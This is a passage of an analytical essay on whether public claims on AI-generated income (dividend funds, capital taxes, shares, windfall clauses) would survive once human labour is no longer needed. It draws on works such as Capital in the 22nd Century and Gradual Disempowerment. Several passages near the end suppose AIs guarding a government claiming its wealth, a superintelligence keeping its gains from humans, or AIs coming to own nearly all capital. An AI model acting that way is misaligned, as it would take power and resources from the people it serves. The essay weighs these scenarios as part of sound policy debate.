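Legal limits explain much of why private owners stayed in control. The caps on how much of a company the Norwegian and Swedish funds could own, and the US government's promise to vote with Intel's board, would have kept those owners in control even if the public had become more eager to replace them. So we can't tell from these cases whether the money made people more content with private ownership.

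These cases cast doubt on the hope that a modest income fund will gradually lead to public control. Governments gained control by deliberately taking it, as Norway did with its oil company and the United States did with U.S. Steel. An AI fund that started with nonvoting shares or a 5% stake would probably need a later law to give it real influence, and by then the companies would have had time to organize against it.

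Alaska and Norway also started with oil that the public already owned, while AI companies have private owners. Sweden's original plan and the Intel deal are closer comparisons in this respect, and owners resisted both.

Even those comparisons are loose. Sweden had exceptionally strong unions, and its plan came just before governments in many countries turned toward freer markets. Alaska has a small population and unusually large oil revenues. The cases are too few and too different to show how much a fund's design contributed to what happened.

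Alaska may be most comparable to New Mexico and Wyoming, which also have large public funds built from oil, gas or mining revenue but don't pay every resident a dividend. Asking people in all three states who should own the oil companies would be a better test of how the dividend affects their views than comparing Alaska with Norway.

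## Whether claims on AI income would last once labour is not needed

Companies now share income with people because they need workers, and governments look after people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. AGI could remove those needs. A public claim on AI income, whether a dividend, a donation contract or a block of shares, would then last only if something else made owners and officials honor it.

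### Capital that no longer needs workers

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war destroys fortunes. He reasoned that rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their share of all wealth keeps rising. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

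In the past, they argue, the need for workers limited this process. Each extra machine earned its owner less and made workers more valuable, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. They compare owners of capital to the owners of a desert's few oases. If they all dig more wells, the price of water falls by more than the supply grows, and together they earn less than before. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this account for the United States, finding that capital does not easily replace labor, which means that σ in the elasticity formula has been below 1.

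Sufficiently capable robots would push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. Owners could then keep adding machines without running out of people to operate them, and capital's share of income, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, would approach 100%. Income would become as unequal as the ownership of capital. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution but 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Many families have most of their savings in a house, which would gain little value from automation.

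If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would stay at about that level. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing, partly because small investors cannot easily buy into private companies. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

### How a public fund falls behind

A public fund that pays dividends faces the same problem as a family that saves less than its neighbors. Suppose the public and private owners each hold $100 of capital and both earn 8% a year. The public fund pays out 5% of its value, as Alaska's does, and reinvests the other 3%. Private owners spend 1% and reinvest 7%. After n years,

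public share = 1.03^n ÷ (1.03^n + 1.07^n)

| Years | Public capital | Private capital | Public share | Public payout that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 50% | $5 |
| 10 | $134 | $197 | 41% | $7 |
| 20 | $181 | $387 | 32% | $9 |
| 50 | $438 | $2,946 | 13% | $22 |
| 100 | $1,922 | $86,772 | 2% | $96 |

The payout more than quadruples in 50 years, so people could live better every decade and hardly notice that their share was shrinking. The size of the payment matters most for buying food or medicine. But for scarce things people bid for, such as land or political influence, the public would be competing with owners who had almost seven times as much capital.

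A lower payout slows the decline. If the fund paid out 3% a year, roughly Norway's rule, it would still have 28% of the capital after 50 years. A steady inflow would work better. If private owners paid 2% of their capital into the fund annually, both sides would grow by 5% a year and the split would stay even. The 2.5% levy Altman proposed in 2021 would be enough if it covered all private capital and the fund kept the shares. A single gift of 5% of a company would not stop the decline. If private owners earned 10% while the public still earned 8%, the decline would be faster, and the public share would be about 6% after 50 years.

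The weakest assumption is that private owners will keep spending only 1% for half a century, since heirs have often squandered fortunes. Trammell and Patel reply that family trusts already limit what heirs can spend, and that AI may make such limits easier to enforce. Their forecast also doesn't depend on every rich family being thrifty, because the families that keep saving would gradually buy most of what the others sell.

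### A tax that capital can escape

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They accept that such a tax would damage growth more than it does today, because lower saving reduces the growth rate itself when machines alone drive growth. But governments would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, so redistribution should become easier in that respect for as long as democracy lasts.

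Collecting the tax would be harder. Companies now hesitate to move to a country without skilled workers, but an automated factory could operate almost anywhere. Suppose an investor with equal capital in two countries responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, it would take more than eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a return of 100%, which is conceivable if robots build more robots, it would take less than one. In 1986, Wright worried that investors would flee a generous basic income, and automation would give a government much less time to respond.

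Owners cannot move land or mines, but natural resources provide only about 5% of the world's income, which limits what a tax on them could raise. In the past, a tax haven could do little if larger countries punished it, because its economy was small. But a haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow those countries. Introducing the essay, Patel wrote that he and his co-author did not see "an obvious solution".

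Shares partly avoid the problem. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company does business or moves. A public fund that already owned part of an AI company would therefore keep its claim if the company moved abroad, but it would own no part of a new company founded there.

Trammell and Patel presume that the main reason to keep private property in a fully automated economy would be to spread power among many owners. Without that reason, they write, society "might as well go fully communist", with the state owning all the capital and dividing the income equally. Under state ownership, AI managers could still compete with one another and respond to prices. If they are right, there is little reason to preserve a system in which a few investors own nearly everything, since it would not spread power.

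### Why governments look after people they need

A tax on capital requires a government that wants to collect it for the public. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, argue that AGI would weaken that motive. They say powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can remove leaders by voting or revolting. A government funded by workers' taxes benefits from good schools, but one funded by taxes from a few AI companies would benefit more from building power stations for their data centers.

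Drago and Laine base their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway avoided the curse, which they credit to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. One reader of *The intelligence curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what institutions can do.

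Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match, since both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014 and had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman spent heavily on public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the infant death rate was still 109 per thousand. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences mainly by threats of revolt, which push rulers to share the income. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove that threat. They add that a ruler who has bought off a rebellious population can always return to repression.

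Another study they cite is more encouraging for the United States. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Still, every oil state has needed people to staff its government and security forces, and AI might replace them too.

This is the central argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials, who can ignore an order, and taxpayers, who can make a tax very hard to collect. If governments and companies replaced these people with AI one job at a time, simply to cut costs or keep up with competitors, people could lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power.

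Public payments could make matters worse. Today a government needs its citizens' taxes, but if most citizens lived on government payments, they would need the government far more than it needed them. A president could threaten to cut off a hostile region or delay the dividend before an election. The Sanders bill carries this risk, as basic income does, because Congress would decide each year whether to approve the payment. Kulveit and colleagues still favor progressive taxes on AI revenue as a temporary measure, but admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the overall process.

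*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, common in such scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could well provoke unrest or strict regulation that slows AI down. This objection makes the outcome less certain, but it mostly applies to the years when governments still need people, so the argument about what happens afterward would remain.

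### What votes can do without labor

Rich countries already support many people whose work the market doesn't value. Trammell and Ho mention the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, and argue that a society could keep making such payments indefinitely. Pensions are among the hardest benefits for politicians to cut, even though retired people cannot go on strike.

Pensions show that a claim on income can outlast a person's working life, but no society has yet tested whether such claims can last when hardly anyone works. Retired people vote, and most workers have their own reason to support pensions because they expect to be old one day. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would receive payments, which should increase the votes for them. But unlike today's workers, the owners who paid would not expect to need the money later.

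*Liberalism Forever*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026), gives a fuller defense of votes. It draws on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich control taxes and the poor can sometimes threaten revolution. When the threat is serious, the rich offer to share, but the poor reject the offer because they expect the rich to cancel the payments once the danger is over. Giving poor people the vote solves this problem because the typical voter then sets taxes even after the threat has passed, and reversing the change takes either broad consent or a coup.

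A second mechanism is politicians' self-interest. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million. A president who needs 50 million voters could give them only $20 each, and would do better to spend the money on roads or research that benefit everyone. This calculation does not depend on whether the voters have jobs.

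Both arguments depend on elections still deciding who governs. A coup is difficult today partly because many soldiers and officials have to go along with it. If machines did their work, a president or company that controlled the machines might need very few accomplices. Goldstein and Salib reply that cheap new weapons could make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that the AIs guarding a government might have goals of their own and want a share of its wealth. The second reply offers people little reassurance, since AIs that won a share for themselves would have no obvious reason to share with anyone else.

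Trammell and Patel also suggest that people who are no longer needed for production could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. They hope that a society could deliberately preserve this kind of influence in a safer way, much as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit go to the gym. A critic who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* points out in a comment under their essay that a virus kills people but leaves data centers running. Rulers who feared such attacks would also have reason to keep the human population small and closely watched. The critic is right that this would be a terrible basis for a welfare state.

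Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Marx, who identified real pressures toward inequality but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states and antitrust laws. Workers won many of those reforms while employers needed their labour and governments needed them to fight wars. This history only partly supports Goldstein and Salib's confidence in democratic institutions, because it can't show how democracies would have responded if workers had not been needed.

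### Whether property would survive

Private owners would also be vulnerable, because shares are valuable only while someone enforces shareholders' rights. Patel argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that once AIs outcompete people economically, humanity's whole stake will depend on existing laws, contracts and property rights. This applies to both a private investor's portfolio and a basic income paid from taxes on AI. Patel proposes making it in the AIs' interest to work within the law.

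Guive Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights*. If AIs could own property, they would lose a lot from a general breakdown of property rights. An AI that helped rob humans would have to fear that other AIs might rob it next, and everyone would work and invest less under that threat.

The AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses a difficult case for this view, the British settlement of Tasmania. In the nineteenth century, settlers took Aboriginal people's land and killed many of them, while property among the settlers remained reasonably secure. Owners can respect each other's rights and still deny them to another group if everyone can tell the groups apart, which would be easy with humans and AIs.

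By the same reasoning, a public fund would be safer holding ordinary shares, identical to those of millions of households and foreign investors, because those shareholders would see an attack on the fund as a threat to themselves. If the fund held a special class of shares, a government or a group of founders could cancel that class without alarming other investors. Bostrom's open investment model relies on a similar alliance of shareholders. Such an alliance would help much less if a few people or AIs had become strong enough to ignore all the other shareholders at once.

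Participants in a LessWrong debate, *On owning galaxies*, disagreed about whether such claims would last. One expected AIs to keep following their makers' published rules, including rules against breaking the law. Money and property would then carry over because nobody would have had time to replace them. Others thought a superintelligent AI would have little reason to hand its gains to humans, or that whoever controlled it would push the old shareholders aside. Technological change has displaced owners before. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

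The critic of *Capital in the 22nd Century* expects AIs to end up owning almost all capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people could. How the rest was divided between public and private human owners would then matter very little.

Most participants in this discussion ask whether property will survive at all, so they can hardly be treating it as a fact of nature. Some of the discussion does invite that charge, since it imagines superintelligence and the settlement of other galaxies while today's shareholders keep their shares. Scott Alexander jokes about this in the title of his response to Laine, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. The title adapts a slogan that Fisher's book helped to popularize, that people can imagine the end of the world more easily than the end of capitalism.

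### What this means for the competing plans

Plans that only pay out income are weaker if people may lose their economic importance. Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Private charity gives the least, followed by basic income, then sovereign wealth funds, then shares that individuals own. A windfall clause is better than charity because a distributor can sue to enforce it, though the suit might fail against a firm more powerful than the courts. The clause gives the public no other power over the company.

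A legislature can end a payment by leaving it out of the budget, but it usually has to seize or sell shares openly to take them back. Alaska's politicians, for example, have cut the dividend from the state's fund, but the state constitution protects the principal. That protection is valuable, but it depends on courts and voters and would disappear if they lost their power. Non-voting shares would do little to prevent that loss.

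The same prospect weakens socialist strategies that depend on labor. Suppose 1,000 workers each add $500 a day to a firm's output. If they all walk out, the firm loses $500,000 a day, less the wages it saves. If AI can immediately do their work at the same cost, the firm loses nothing. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose bargaining power for this reason. Sweden's unions could demand a share of company ownership because employers needed their members and their wage restraint. Blake's plan for workers to take over technology companies also assumes that workers can stop production, and Wright's "inexhaustible strike fund" would be useless to people with no work to withhold. The left would therefore have fewer ways to change ownership, even though its argument for doing so would be stronger.

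Trammell and Ho describe a possible substitute for the strike, in which citizens would own equipment fitted with a "kill switch" and could shut down part of the economy if the government stopped respecting their rights. They offer it mainly to illustrate what tangible control over capital would mean, and warn that destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. A hacker might trigger the switches, or a government might quietly disable them. Owners would also need to act together, because shutting down one machine would achieve as little as one worker staying home.

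Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful by developing technology that helps them instead of replacing them. Trammell and Patel see no hope of preserving the need for labor permanently, since rising wages would make it ever more profitable to build a full replacement for workers. A delay could still be valuable if people used the time to secure claims that didn't depend on their work.

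Both sides therefore have a reason to act before AGI that is separate from the low cost of early promises. Labor still earns about 60% of US income, and governments still need to tax it. If small payments calmed voters during these years, as the left's causal argument predicts, the public could trade its best chance to gain control of AI companies for very little. But holding out for full public ownership is also risky, because people who failed to win it in time might get neither votes in the companies nor payments from them. A levy paid in voting shares would reduce both risks if it started while workers still had bargaining power, since the public's stake would grow without a new political victory each year.

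People in countries without major AI companies would have the least protection. They can't vote in American elections, and Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones once cheap labor no longer attracts investment. A global windfall clause would at least give them a claim, but they would have almost no power to enforce it themselves and would depend on a distributor's lawyers and foreign courts.
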